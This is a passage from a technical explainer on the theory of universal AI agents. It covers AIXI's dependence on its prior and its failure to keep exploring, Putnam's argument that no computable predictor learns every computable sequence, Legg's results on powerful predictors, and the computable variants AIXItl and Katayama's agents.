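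5. Compare the two buttons. Pressing right earns nothing under $\nu$ and at most 1 under $\xi$, so its value is at most 1/101. The value of pressing left is whatever $\xi$ predicts for that policy. As long as this is above 0.01, AIXI presses left.

Pressing the right button once would show the agent that the button is safe, but the agent never presses it because it estimates a 99% chance that doing so would ruin it.

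The same mixture still predicts well. It gives every string at least 0.005 times the probability that $\xi$ gives it, which adds less than 3 to Solomonoff's bound. Prediction errors shrink because the evidence arrives whatever the agent does, whereas an agent that never tries an action may never correct a false belief about it.

AIXI can fail even in a passive world. Suppose the task is to predict bits for a reward of 1 per correct bit, and the dogma is a policy that gets every third bit right. AIXI then gets a third of the possible reward, while tossing a coin would get half. This world has no penalty for changing guesses, but AIXI's class includes worlds that do. An AIXI that maximizes only the next reward does succeed at sequence prediction, because possible penalties in later cycles don't affect its choices.

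Leike and Hutter call the machines behind such a prior unnatural, but it is hard to say what a natural machine is. Markus Müller tried in 2010 to derive one from how easily machines simulate each other, and found that the probability distribution he was looking for does not exist. Another idea is to require short translation programs between the chosen machine and some standard one. But someone would still have to choose the standard machine, and the requirement would hardly exclude dogmatic priors, since the dogmatic machine in the example can run the ordinary machine's programs with fewer than ten extra bits. The construction proves that universality alone cannot prevent AIXI from being dogmatic, but not that AIXI would be dogmatic on an ordinary reference machine.

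### When AIXI stops exploring

Genewein and colleagues count AIXI's handling of exploration among its strengths. AIXI explores when it expects the information to increase its future reward and stops once it is certain enough, so it needs no separate rule for when to try something new. This behaviour is optimal on average under AIXI's prior, but AIXI may stop exploring too early in the environment it is actually in.

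Hutter had conjectured that AIXI's average performance over time would approach the optimum in every computable environment. Laurent Orseau refuted this in 2010. According to *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011), the key idea of Orseau's proof is that AIXI eventually stops exploring, and the result covers every Bayesian agent with a fixed prior. Lattimore and Hutter call it somewhat surprising, because people usually assume that Bayesian agents balance exploration and reward in a principled way. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* attributes the failure to discounting. An agent that values early rewards more than late ones has to start collecting them before it has learned much, so it relies on its prior and then explores too little to correct the prior's bias.

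Lattimore and Hutter asked whether any agent could do better in the class of deterministic computable environments. Their strong standard requires the agent to eventually match the best possible performance. Their weak standard requires this only on average, so the agent may keep making serious mistakes if they become rare enough.

The proof that no agent meets the strong standard applies whenever a program can compute how the agent discounts. For example, an agent might value each reward 1% less than the one before. In the first world, "up" gives a reward of 0.5 and "down" gives 0. To be optimal in the limit, the agent must, from some cycle $T$ onward, never press down 29 times in a row, because every such run would pull its expected reward well below 0.5. The second world is identical until $T$. After that, the first 28 consecutive presses of down give 0 and each further one gives 1. The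 agent never presses down long enough to discover this, so it continues to get at most 0.5 per cycle, although pressing down would be worth about 0.75 even counting the 28 empty cycles. Meeting the strong standard requires an agent to stop exploring at length, which prevents it from discovering rewards that only long exploration would reveal.

No deterministic computable agent can meet the weak standard, because an environment can run the agent's program and reward only actions that differ from the ones it chooses, as in the proof that AIXI is not computable. If the agent must be patient enough, no agent, computable or not, can meet the standard. Lattimore and Hutter prove this for a discount under which half of the remaining weight always lies beyond twice the agent's present age. Such an agent would repeatedly have to explore for as long as it had already lived, and the reward lost by exploring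 would never become a negligible share of its total reward.

With ordinary geometric discounting, where each reward counts a fixed percentage less than the one before, an agent can meet the weak standard. Lattimore and Hutter's agent goes through a list of all deterministic computable environments and acts optimally for the first one that fits its history. In cycle $k$, it also has a $1/k$ probability of starting a burst of random actions that lasts about $\log k$ cycles. New bursts keep occurring forever and grow longer, but the fraction of time the agent spends on them tends to zero.

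That agent is incomputable, but here a smaller class really does help. If a program can list the class and every environment in it is computable, the agent needs only a source of random numbers to run. Lattimore and Hutter's example is the class of finite-state Markov decision processes whose transitions are deterministic and whose rewards are rational numbers. (In a Markov decision process, or MDP, the next observation and reward depend only on the latest observation and action.)

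Other researchers have also added exploration from outside. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* recommends Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws one environment at random according to its current beliefs and acts for a while as if it were real. *A Model-Free Universal AI* modifies Self-AIXI, a variant of AIXI that predicts the values of its own actions, so that it chooses at random in a small fixed share of cycles. The paper proves that the modified agent comes within a margin of optimal behaviour that depends on the size of this share. The proof does not need the unjustified assumptions of an earlier one.

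All this exploration is dangerous if the environment contains traps. If one of two buttons destroys the agent, and the agent picks a button at random in 1% of cycles, its chance of surviving a thousand cycles is below 1%. Neither of Lattimore and Hutter's standards counts this as a failure, because both compare the agent with the best policy from its current situation, and all policies do equally well once the agent is in a trap it cannot leave. Lattimore and Hutter admit the problem and think that learning algorithms cannot avoid it in environments where some mistakes can't be undone.

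*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) mainly argues that asymptotic optimality dooms an agent where traps exist. Asymptotic optimality is a much weaker requirement than low regret, because regret counts what the agent could have earned from the beginning, while asymptotic optimality only requires the agent to eventually do as well as possible from its current position. The paper gives the example of one author who wondered as a child whether jumping from high enough would let him fly. Because he never tested this, he was not asymptotically optimal. The paper adds that AIXI may also decide at some point that more exploration is not worth the risk. Orseau's result exposes this behaviour as a defect, but it may also keep an agent alive if the dangers its prior predicts are real.

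### Legg's taxonomy of environments

Many classes of environments lie between passive prediction and the full class. Legg sorted them by how much of the history can affect what happens next, and asked which of them allow a self-optimising agent, meaning one whose expected future reward converges to that of an agent that knew the environment from the start. Unlike Lattimore and Hutter's standards, this one counts falling into hell as a failure.

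| Class | What the next observation or reward can depend on | Example | Can an agent be self-optimising? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Totally passive | Earlier observations only | A pebble that moves round a ring by throws of a die | Yes, since all agents do equally well |
| Computable sequence prediction | Earlier observations and, for the reward, the latest guess | The digits of π | Yes |
| Classification | The case just shown and the agent's answer | Naming a disease from a patient's measurements | Yes |
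| Bandit | The latest action | A row of levers with fixed odds | Yes |
| Repeated game | The moves of the current match | Chess, one match after another | Yes |
| Ergodic MDP | The latest observation and action, with a way back from everywhere | The pebble, if the agent chooses its direction | Yes |
| Any MDP | The latest observation and action | The doors to heaven and hell | No |
| POMDP | A state that the agent sees only in part | The pebble, seen through an unreliable sensor | Not in general |

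An MDP is ergodic if some policy keeps every observation reachable from every other, without restricting returns to a fixed period. Classification problems and bandits are special cases. Repeated games are not, because an opening position can recur only at the start of a match. Legg avoids this problem by treating each match as a single action, which turns the game into a bandit. The trick is valid, but the resulting convergence can mean little in practice. With 30 options per move and 40 moves per match, the bandit has about $10^{59}$ levers, and Legg notes that being self-optimising doesn't imply anything about how fast an agent converges.

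The table matters for the choice of class because Hutter proved that if any agent is self-optimising throughout a class, then so is the agent that maximises expected reward under a mixture over that class. The guarantee for ergodic MDPs follows from this theorem, and so does one for bandits, provided that the agent looks further ahead over time.

Placing AIXI in a bandit does not give it the same guarantee. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* shows that a dogmatic prior can keep AIXI on any lever that yields some reward, or in any loop of an MDP that does. This can happen even when the true environment lets the agent recover from mistakes, because its prior still gives weight to environments where it can't. To get the guarantee, a designer has to remove those environments from the agent's class.

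### Whether to assume the traps away

Legg concludes that theorists should focus on classes in which a general agent can at least learn to behave optimally. This is a better argument for a smaller class than incomputability is, because restricting the class yields a theorem about what the agent will do. It can also make computation easier. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* reports that agents can approach the best expected performance in polynomial time for MDPs with few states and no traps. With traps, even approximating the best policy is NP-hard for a small number of deterministic hypotheses, so a fast general method would also solve many other problems that have no known fast solution.

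The objection is that the real world has traps. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* gives the example of jumping off a cliff, and adds that the problem is especially acute when other agents are involved, since they have memories. Someone who has been cheated once may never trust the cheat again, whatever the cheat does later. An agent whose class contains only recoverable environments assigns traps a probability of zero, and no evidence can change that. It explores boldly because it is falsely certain that it can recover from any mistake, even jumping off a cliff.

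So the restriction is justified where a designer can ensure that the environment meets it. For example, a program that forecasts tomorrow's weather does not change the weather, and a simulated game restarts after every defeat. In other settings, assuming that every step is reversible replaces the problem with an easier one.

Keeping the full class does not solve the harder problem either. AIXI accounts for possible traps, but it has only its prior for judging an unmarked door, and a universal prior can overestimate or underestimate the danger. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* attributes the problem more to the usual guarantees than to the agent, because they require good results in every environment in the class, and no agent can achieve that with the two doors. On this view, the theory needs a standard of success that does not penalize an agent for falling into a trap it could not have foreseen.

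Most people never test whether a cliff is dangerous, because they have seen things fall or someone has warned them. Such passive learning does little harm because the evidence comes without a risky action, and Solomonoff's bound is small for the same reason. An agent could likewise watch for a long time before it acts. But its prior would still have to connect what happens to others with what would happen to itself, and a dogmatic prior can break that connection.

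## Why no computable predictor covers all computable environments

Solomonoff's bound holds for an ideal predictor that no computer can run. No computable predictor can learn to predict every computable environment, even if it is allowed to learn more slowly than the ideal. Each one fails in some computable environment that is passive, meaning that the only task is to predict the next bit, so no computable agent can succeed in all computable environments either. Hilary Putnam published this argument in 1963, a year before Solomonoff's main paper on universal prediction. The proof that AIXI is not computable uses a similar trick.

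### Putnam's argument

Putnam was criticising Rudolf Carnap, a philosopher who wanted a formula for how strongly evidence supports a prediction. *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (Sterkenburg, 2018) recounts that Putnam treated such a formula as the design of a learning machine and set two conditions for it. The machine must eventually detect every computable pattern, because human scientists would, and it must be computable, because otherwise nobody could follow it. Putnam proved that no machine meets both conditions.

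For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence in which the predictor never gives the actual next bit a probability above one half. At each step, we calculate the probability that the predictor gives to a 1 as the next bit, given the bits so far. If this is more than one half, we write 0. Otherwise we write 1.

It is easy to construct by hand a bit sequence that Laplace's rule predicts badly. The rule estimates probabilities from counts. After $n$ bits, of which $s$ were 1s, it assigns probability $(s+1)/(n+2)$ to the next bit being 1.

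| Bits so far | Probability of a 1 | Bit to write |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 10 | 2/4 | 1 |
| 101 | 3/5 | 0 |
| 1010 | 3/6 | 1 |
| 10101 | 4/7 | 0 |

The result is the simple alternating sequence 101010…, but Laplace's rule never gives the correct next bit a probability above one half. A better predictor, which keeps separate counts of what follows a 0 and what follows a 1, would soon learn the alternation. The sequence that defeats this predictor starts 110110011001 and goes on repeating 1100. A predictor with a longer memory would learn that sequence too, but the same construction would yield another that it could not learn.

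The sequence is always computable, because a program can run the predictor and write the less likely bit. If the program can calculate the probabilities only to a given precision, it cannot always distinguish exactly one half from slightly more, but it can always find a bit with a probability below 0.51, which is enough.

The defeated predictor's total error grows without limit. A standard measure of error is log loss, the negative logarithm (here to base 2) of the probability that a predictor gave to the bit that occurred. The defeated predictor loses at least 1 per bit, or at least a million over a million bits, while a predictor with the pattern built in loses nothing. By contrast, the universal mixture's total loss on any sequence exceeds that of any given computable predictor by at most that predictor's complexity, so by at most 1,000 if the predictor has a complexity of 1,000 bits.

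Putnam's argument also implies that no program can list exactly the computable environments. If one could, a mixture over the passive environments on the list would be a computable predictor that learns them all. The recipe for a computable near-optimal agent requires a class that a program can list, so it does not apply here.

### Two early replies

Carnap replied by restricting the class to laws of finite span, in which the next symbol depends on a fixed number of symbols just before it. Putnam's example had been a sequence that is red at every prime-numbered position, and Carnap answered that no physicist would take such a law seriously. Putnam thought scientists could discover the law, so any model of their reasoning should be able to as well.

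This is much the same dispute as the one about AIXI, and Carnap's position does have an advantage. A computable predictor can learn every law of finite span by combining counts for longer and longer memories, so the sequence that defeats it must lie outside Carnap's class. However, the class no longer contains the law about primes.

Putnam's own solution was the ordinary scientific method. Scientists propose hypotheses over time, and at each point they predict with the earliest one that still fits the data. If someone eventually proposes a true computable hypothesis, they will settle on it. Sterkenburg objects that this only moves the problem to the supply of hypotheses, because no program can propose every computable hypothesis without also proposing some that fail to give predictions. The method therefore either depends on an incomputable source of hypotheses or misses some patterns. A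 Bayesian predictor with access to the same source would do equally well.

### A class that contains its own mixture

Solomonoff worked independently of Putnam, and Leonid Levin gave the theory a rigorous form around 1970. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) presents Solomonoff and Levin's class as an attempt to avoid Putnam's argument. They admitted programs that may get stuck, rather than trying to list only those that always deliver a prediction.

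In Levin's version, a machine reads an endless stream of coin flips and writes bits that it can never erase. The probability of a string is the chance that the machine's output begins with it. Suppose a machine writes 1, then starts a search and writes another bit only if the search succeeds. The string 1 has probability one, but if the search never ends, 10 and 11 both have probability zero. Because their probabilities add up to less than that of the string 1, the machine defines a semimeasure rather than a measure.

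Such probabilities are lower semicomputable. To approximate the probability of a string, a program can try more and more streams of coin flips, run the machine for longer on each, and add up the share of streams that have produced the string so far. The total never decreases, because the machine never erases a bit of its output.

A program can list all these machines, since it does not have to check which of them run forever. The mixture over the list is also such a machine, because it uses its first few coin flips to choose a machine and the rest to run it. So the class contains a member that dominates every other member, unlike the class of computable probability rules.

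Hutter remarked in *On the Existence and Convergence Computable Universal Priors* (2003) that the mixture's membership in its own class is not in itself important for prediction. Dominance is enough for the guarantee. Membership matters for the more ambitious claim that the universal mixture is one of the possible methods and does as well as any of them.

### Why the predictions are harder to compute than the mixture

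A program can approximate the mixture's probabilities from below, using estimates that never decrease, but the resulting estimate of a prediction can rise or fall because a prediction is a ratio. The probability that the next bit is 1 equals the mixture's probability for the history followed by 1, divided by its probability for the history alone. If the current estimates of these two probabilities are 0.10 and 0.20, the ratio is 0.5. It falls to 0.4 when the second estimate rises to 0.25, then rises to 0.6 when the first reaches 0.15.

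Leike and Hutter proved in 2015 that the predictions are not lower semicomputable. Sterkenburg gives a simpler proof, again by contradiction, which starts by assuming that a program could approximate every prediction from below.

1. Consider the histories 1, 11, 111 and so on. The sequence of all 1s is computable, so the universal predictor learns it, and the probability of another 1 eventually exceeds one half.
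2. Run the approximations for all these histories in parallel until one of them rises above one half. Since an approximation from below never falls, the true probability is above one half as well.
3. Write that history, followed by a 0.
4. Continue with 1s. A sequence that has only 1s from here on is also computable, so the search succeeds again. Write another 0 when it does, and repeat forever.

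If the search succeeded after three 1s and then after six more, the sequence would begin 11101111110. A program can write the whole sequence, so the universal predictor is guaranteed to learn it. But at every 0, the predictor assigned a probability above one half to a 1. This contradicts the guarantee, so the assumed program cannot exist.

The predictions are still limit computable. The proof does not rule this out, because a guess that rises above one half may later fall back below it, and the program could already have written a 0 in the wrong place.

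One response is to accept every limit computable predictor as a possible method and look for the best of them. Putnam's original argument then applies again. With a halting oracle, a program can calculate any such predictor's probabilities and output the less likely bit at each step. This sequence is limit computable, and the predictor never learns it. Sterkenburg shows that the same thing happens at every higher level of the arithmetical hierarchy. The universal predictor still learns every computable sequence, but no level contains a predictor that is at least as good as every other predictor at that level.

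### Legg's theorems on powerful predictors

No computable predictor can learn every computable sequence. Legg's *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) examines what a predictor would need to learn all the simple ones. It allows predictors unlimited time, memory and data, and counts a sequence as learned as long as the predictor eventually stops making mistakes on it.

A simple predictor can learn some very complex sequences. For example, one that always predicts 0 learns any sequence that starts with a million random bits and continues with zeros forever. But no simple predictor can learn all sequences up to a high complexity. The sequence that defeats a predictor is at most slightly more complex than the predictor, because the program for it needs only the predictor's code and an instruction to output the opposite of each prediction. A predictor that learns every sequence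 of complexity up to $n$ bits must therefore have a complexity of at least $n$ bits, minus a constant.

Legg also described a predictor that comes close to this minimum. Its code contains the number of programs of at most $n$ bits that never stop producing output. To predict the next bit, it runs all programs of at most $n$ bits in parallel until that many have written enough bits, then uses the next bit from one whose output matches the data so far. For sequences of up to 1,000 bits of complexity, the stored number takes about 1,021 bits, and the rest of the code has a fixed length. Most of the predictor's complexity is therefore information about which programs keep running, which it could not learn from the sequence.

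Only sequences that are extremely slow to compute cause the difficulty. A single short predictor learns every sequence for which some program writes the $n$th bit in fewer than $2^n$ steps for all large $n$. After seeing $n$ bits, the predictor runs every program of at most $n$ bits for $2^{n+1}$ steps. It then finds the first program, in a fixed order, that has reproduced the data and written a further bit, and predicts that bit. Legg notes that a much looser limit, such as $2^{2^n}$ steps, would also work if the predictor were correspondingly slower.

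This is a strong argument for limiting the running time of environments, since one computable predictor can then cover the whole class. But that predictor is impractical, because after only 50 bits it may need about $5 \times 10^{30}$ steps to make its next prediction. A predictor about as fast as the environments would again fail on one of them, because an environment can run the predictor and output the opposite of its prediction in hardly any extra time. Legg concludes that a useful theory would probably have to limit both the sequences and the predictors, and also consider how quickly the predictors learn, which makes the analysis much harder.

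Legg's last theorem shows a limit on what mathematicians can prove about powerful predictors. Given a formal system that proves only true statements, a program can search its proofs for any statement of the form "predictor $p$ learns every sequence of complexity up to $n$" and print $p$ if it finds one. The program needs a fixed amount of code plus a description of $n$, which takes about 30 bits when $n$ is a million. If the fixed code takes 1,000 bits, any predictor the program prints has a complexity of at most about 1,030 bits. But a predictor that learns all these sequences needs about a million bits, so the search can never succeed.

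The system therefore cannot prove that some powerful predictors are powerful. Legg estimates that, for reasonable choices of axioms and reference machine, this begins at a complexity of around 1,000 bits. He adds that the results also apply to computable reinforcement learners, which must predict their rewards. He expects the development of very general predictors to become mainly experimental.

However, the standard in these theorems is demanding. A predictor must learn every sequence up to a certain complexity, including sequences for which computing a few bits would take longer than the age of the universe. Even if no one can prove that a predictor meets this standard, there can be good evidence that it works on weather records or English text.

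### Sterkenburg's and Neth's objections

Sterkenburg concludes that there can be no universal prediction method. Limit computability does not solve this problem, though defenders of Solomonoff's theory might argue that it is close enough because a program can approximate the ideal predictions. Anyone who uses the approximation has to decide when to stop it and announce a prediction. If a program makes that decision, the whole procedure is a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it. If no program could make the decision, a computer cannot achieve the ideal.

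If the predictor need not be computable, Sterkenburg sees little reason to include programs that get stuck. A mixture over exactly the computable probability rules gives probabilities that add up to one, and it rests on the more natural assumption that some computable rule generates the data. This is a fair challenge to AIXI's slightly wider class, although of the two classes, a program can list only the wider one.

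Solomonoff proposed the ideal as a "gold standard" for computable predictors. Sterkenburg thinks this gives engineers almost no guidance. Any computable predictor, even Laplace's rule, counts as an approximation to the ideal under some choice of reference machine and running-time limit. The advice then amounts to including as many hypotheses as possible, with no basis for favouring any of them.

Neth (2022) argues in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that computable approximations to different universal mixtures need not come to agree as data accumulate. This puts two common defences of the theory in conflict. Defenders answer the complaint that predictions depend on the reference machine by saying that the mixtures themselves come to agree, and the complaint that the mixtures are incomputable by saying that computable approximations exist.

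Agreement in the limit depends on dominance, which gives every computable sequence a positive probability. A computable predictor cannot do this, because it gives each bit of the sequence that defeats it a probability of at most one half. Its probability for the first $n$ bits is therefore at most $2^{-n}$, which tends to zero. Neth illustrates the problem with the uniform measure, which treats every bit as an independent fair coin flip. Laplace's rule has the same problem on the sequence 101010…, where its estimates stay close to one half. The estimates of the predictor with separate counts approach certainty on that sequence, so the disagreement grows with more data.

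Neth considers the reply that approximations are only useful computational tools and that the ideal mixture remains the real standard. This reply works if the user can keep computing until the approximation is close to the ideal. But the user has no general procedure for knowing when that is, and two people who stop at different points, or start from different machines, may never agree. A guarantee about ideal predictors therefore does not automatically apply to the programs people run in their place, though the dilemma does not refute either defence taken alone.

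### The ideal as a limit of improving algorithms

A more modest defence treats the ideal as a limit that algorithms approach as they get more time. With a budget of $N$, an algorithm can run all programs of up to $N$ bits for $N$ steps each and average the predictions of those that fit the data. For a fixed history, the result approaches the ideal prediction as $N$ grows, but the algorithm can't compute how close it is. Given the first binary digits of the probability that a random program halts, it could run programs until the total weight of those that had halted matched the digits. Each further digit would halve the maximum weight of the halting programs it had missed. But no program can calculate all these digits, so the missing information is of the same kind as the number built into Legg's predictor.

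Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, give the fullest recent version of this defence. They accept that any computable predictor can be outperformed by an unlimited margin by another that takes about the same time and predicts the opposite. Adding the second predictor to the mixture doesn't solve the problem, because yet another can outperform the enlarged mixture. They still think the theory needs an uncomputable ideal, because no amount of data can determine how a learner should generalise.

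One example is an unknown function from the numbers 0 to 18 to the same numbers. A learner sees that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and has to predict where 0 goes. About 288 quintillion functions fit the three observations, and each possible answer is correct for exactly one nineteenth of them. Most people would guess that every number goes to itself, but a cubic formula fits equally well and sends 0 to 9. Experience with earlier problems does not settle which answer is right, since the learner would have to assume that the next problem resembles them.

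Any learner therefore needs a preference that does not come from the data. Ebtekar and colleagues propose to favour short programs that have access to all the information the learner already has, such as its software and stored files. This is their answer to the complaint about reference machines: a programming language that the learner already knows is part of that information, and programs in it are short. They then compare the ideal predictor with any rival $p$ on data $x$:

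$$\text{loss of the ideal} - \text{loss of } p \;\leq\; I(p:x) + c$$

Here $I(p:x)$ measures how much the rival's code would help the ideal predict the data, beyond the information the ideal already had, and $c$ is a constant that depends only on the reference machine. A rival whose code contains the results of 20 future games between evenly matched teams can beat the ideal by about 20 bits, plus the constant. A long string of unrelated random bits gives a rival no such advantage. Ebtekar and colleagues also prove that no short program can reliably create useful information of this kind, even with random numbers.

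The theorem improves on the older bound, which depends on the rival's full complexity even if most of its code is irrelevant to the data. It also gives a more definite answer to Sterkenburg's question about which mixture to approximate, although people with different information will have different ideals. But the theorem covers only the incomputable ideal. A rival can run a computable approximation's code and predict the opposite, so it can gain on the approximation forever without storing any future bits.

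Ebtekar and colleagues cite some evidence that modern AI systems roughly approximate the ideal. They describe one line of work in which wide neural networks with random weights are disproportionately likely to compute functions that much narrower networks can also compute, and another in which researchers trained a network to approximate universal prediction on data from random programs with a time limit. Ebtekar and colleagues say it is still unknown whether the preference for narrow networks extends to short programs in general. Sterkenburg is sceptical of similar findings because he thinks they identify one useful preference for simple functions without connecting it to a universal one.

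The two sides disagree more about what the mathematics is for than about the mathematics itself. For every computable sequence, some computable predictor learns it, but no single computable predictor learns them all. Letting an algorithm use more computation over time does not help if a program sets the schedule, because the result is still a single computable predictor. Ebtekar and colleagues recommend that a general AI system aim for their bound at least when it has far more computing power than the rival it is compared with. For a system that has to run, this recommendation covers only rivals that need much less computation than the system does.

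## AIXItl: limits on time and program length

Hutter tried to make AIXI computable in the same paper that introduced it. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* contains two constructions that are easy to confuse. One is a mixture that includes only environments with short, fast programs. The other, AIXItl, keeps every environment and limits the agent to short, fast programs. (The letters stand for time and length.)

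Ideally, an agent that takes $t$ steps per cycle would do at least as well as every other agent that takes $t$ steps. Hutter doubted that such an agent exists, for much the same reason that no computable predictor does at least as well as all the others. He settled for one that takes a fixed multiple of $t$ steps.

### The mixture over bounded environments

The bounded mixture is the universal mixture without the long and slow programs:

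$$\xi^{tl} := \sum_{\rho\,:\,\ell(\rho)\le l,\; t(\rho)\le t} 2^{-\ell(\rho)}\,\rho$$

Each $\rho$ is an environment whose program has at most $l$ bits and needs at most $t$ steps to calculate a probability. The mixture dominates all of these environments, so it predicts well if the real environment, or a close approximation, is among them.

Hutter called this class "worth being studied" because many tasks belong to it. Someone who knows the rule behind a sequence can often calculate the sequence quickly, and the same goes for many classification problems and for finding the lowest value of a function. Hutter was less sure about the chemistry of biomolecules and about games against a strong opponent, because the opponent's thinking is part of the environment.

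Computation time grows exponentially with $l$ because the sum has a term for every program of up to $l$ bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of programs. Planning time grows exponentially with the number of cycles the agent looks ahead. With two actions and two percepts, an agent that looks ten cycles ahead must consider $4^{10}$, or about a million, continuations. The agent takes about $2^l$ times as long as one that knows the environment and plans by checking every continuation.

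Hutter writes that this agent would be practically useless even if the factor $2^l$ did not matter. In chess, the theory guarantees that it plays at least as well as a program that checks every continuation, but such a program plays badly because it can look only a few moves ahead in a reasonable time. Good chess programs rely on shortcuts, which restricting the environments does not provide. Predicting the next bit requires no planning, and Hutter's follow-up paper, *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, concludes that time-limited mixtures suit prediction but fail for agents that act.

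### How AIXItl chooses an action

AIXItl therefore searches for good agents instead of good models of the environment. In every cycle, each candidate program outputs an action and a rating, which is its estimate of the reward it will collect from then on. AIXItl takes the action with the highest rating.

A useless program could give itself the highest possible rating. To prevent this, AIXItl accepts a program only if there is a proof that, in every possible history, the program's rating is no higher than the future reward that the universal mixture predicts for it.

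1. Go through every bit string of a chosen length $l_P$ and keep those that encode a valid proof that some program never overrates itself.
2. Discard any of these programs that has more than $l$ bits.
3. Run each remaining program on the history so far, for at most $t$ steps in this cycle. A program that runs out of time gets a rating of 0.
4. Take the action proposed by the program with the highest rating.
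5. Observe the result and return to step 3.

The first two steps happen only once. Suppose that three programs rate their actions at 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, but the third has no proof. AIXItl discards the third program at the start and follows the second. In the next cycle, it may follow the first.

A program can prove a lower bound on its expected future reward under the universal mixture, even though the mixture is not computable. The expected reward is a sum over environments, and leaving some of them out can only make it smaller. If a program's rating is the sum of rewards from the environments it has simulated so far, that rating therefore never exceeds its true value under the mixture. With more time, such programs can bring their ratings arbitrarily close to the value of the best policy.

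The ratings are thus still judged against the full universal mixture, including environments that run far longer than $t$ steps. A candidate can sometimes account for these slow environments without running them. Hutter compares this with the digits of π, which a short program can calculate slowly and a longer program quickly. Someone who proves that the two programs give the same digits can use the quick one to find out what the slow one would print.

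### What the optimality theorem guarantees

Hutter's theorem applies to any program of at most $l$ bits that needs at most $t$ steps per cycle and has a proof of at most $l_P$ bits that its self-rating is never too high. It guarantees that after every history, AIXItl's self-rating is at least as high as that program's. Hutter calls this being "effectively more or equally intelligent".

The theorem compares programs' ratings of themselves, which can differ from the reward they would earn. Suppose one candidate would earn 0.9 but can justify a rating of only 0.5, while another would earn 0.6 and rates itself at 0.6. AIXItl follows the second and earns 0.3 less than it would have by following the first. The paper's abstract reflects this limitation by describing AIXItl as only "effectively" more intelligent than any other agent with the same bounds.

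Hutter points out that AIXItl could reject a good program because it chooses good actions quickly but needs far too long to justify them. AIXItl could also reject a program that never overrates itself, if the proof of this is very long or doesn't exist. It can also switch programs in the middle of a plan, and a chess program may have difficulty continuing a game that another program started.

### The cost for programs of 100 bits

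With $l = 100$, AIXItl runs about $10^{30}$ programs in every cycle. If each takes a million steps, a computer that performs $10^{18}$ steps per second needs about 40 billion years to choose one action, roughly three times the age of the universe. Yet a 100-bit program is only about as long as twelve characters of ordinary text.

The search for proofs takes additional time of order $l_P^2 \cdot 2^{l_P}$, and $l_P$ is typically much larger than $l$, because a proof about a program has to describe the program. With proofs of 1,000 bits, AIXItl would have to check about $10^{301}$ strings before its first action. AIXItl's code is short, since it contains little more than the search procedure and the three limits.

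The follow-up paper suggests that a direct implementation might still work in toy environments, because Levin search, which also tries out all programs, has solved a variety of problems despite having the same factor $2^l$. Hutter expects the factor to be very difficult to remove without giving up universality. Better theorem provers or heuristic search might help to find good programs faster, but he admits that this seems to move the problem of AI to a different level without solving it.

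### When the proof requirement prevents learning

Hutter uses encryption to show the difference between learning from little experience and learning with little computation. In the RSA system, anyone can encrypt a message with a public number, but decrypting it requires the number's two prime factors. The rule "find the factors and decrypt" is short, so AIXI can learn it from very little data, but following it takes extremely long when the number is large. AIXItl could in theory find the factors during its initial search, but the search would take impractically long.

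The forum post *How to make AIXI-tl incapable of learning* describes a game in which a similar difficulty may keep AIXItl from learning something obvious. In each round, the player sees a 512-bit string, presses 0 or 1, and then sees a 256-bit string. The first string is always the SHA-512 hash of the second. SHA-512 is a standard function that is easy to compute but very hard to reverse. The player always earns a dollar for pressing 1 and nothing for pressing 0. A person would soon ignore the strings and press 1.

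AIXItl's candidates must base their ratings on environments that fit the whole history. For past rounds, the simplest such environments store the 256-bit strings and calculate the hashes from them. In the current round, a candidate has seen only the hash and cannot prove that any 256-bit string produces it, so it can count only environments that treat this round as an exception. Among these, one that rewards pressing 0 this time might have a shorter program than one that still rewards pressing 1. AIXItl would then press 0, and the same thing would happen in the next round, no matter how many rounds it had played.

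A commenter objected that the strings have nothing to do with the reward, so AIXItl should ignore them like random noise. The author replied that a false hash would be a sign that the game has changed, and that AIXItl treats a hash it cannot verify like one it knows to be false. The reply seems right, because an environment that ignores the link between the strings has to store an extra 512 bits for every past round and so has almost no weight. But the post does not prove that an ordinary reference machine would favour 0.

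### Katayama's computable variants

*Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* (Katayama, 2019) removes the limit on program length and replaces the fixed time limit with a programming language in which every program finishes. Typed lambda calculi, for example, prevent endless loops by restricting how parts of a program can fit together. Such a language can still simulate a Turing machine with any given time limit.

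The agent can choose an action without simulating all of the infinitely many environments in the class. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the environments simulated so far have 90% of the total weight. They contribute 0.6 to the value of going left and 0.3 to the value of going right. The remaining environments can add at most 0.1 to either value, so going left is better and the agent can stop simulating. More generally, Katayama proves that a program can calculate the value of each action to any desired precision.

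Ties are still a problem, as they are for AIXI. Katayama avoids them by making tiny random changes to the prior weights, for instance by less than one part in $2^{64}$. With probability one, the agent can then always compute the best action exactly, though this may take a very long time when two values are close. If there is a deadline, the agent can choose at random among the actions whose values it has not yet told apart.

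The comparison with AIXItl in the paper's title needs correcting because Katayama takes AIXItl's limits to apply to the environment programs, which is true of Hutter's bounded mixture but not of AIXItl. Katayama's class of environments is broader than the bounded mixture's, but not broader than the class AIXItl uses for its ratings, which contains every computable environment.

Katayama's class cannot contain them all, because a program can list it, and Putnam's argument shows that no program can list the full class. Katayama considers the class large enough for the real world. A computer in the world may run forever, but it does only a limited amount of work between the agent's actions, and a program that always finishes can simulate that work. This seems a reasonable assumption about the world, and it allows the agent to calculate its expected reward instead of only proving a lower bound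 on it. The agent is hardly more practical, though, since it has to simulate the environment many times in each cycle, and Katayama doubts that it could match the real world's parallel processing.

### When others can see the agent's code or its heat

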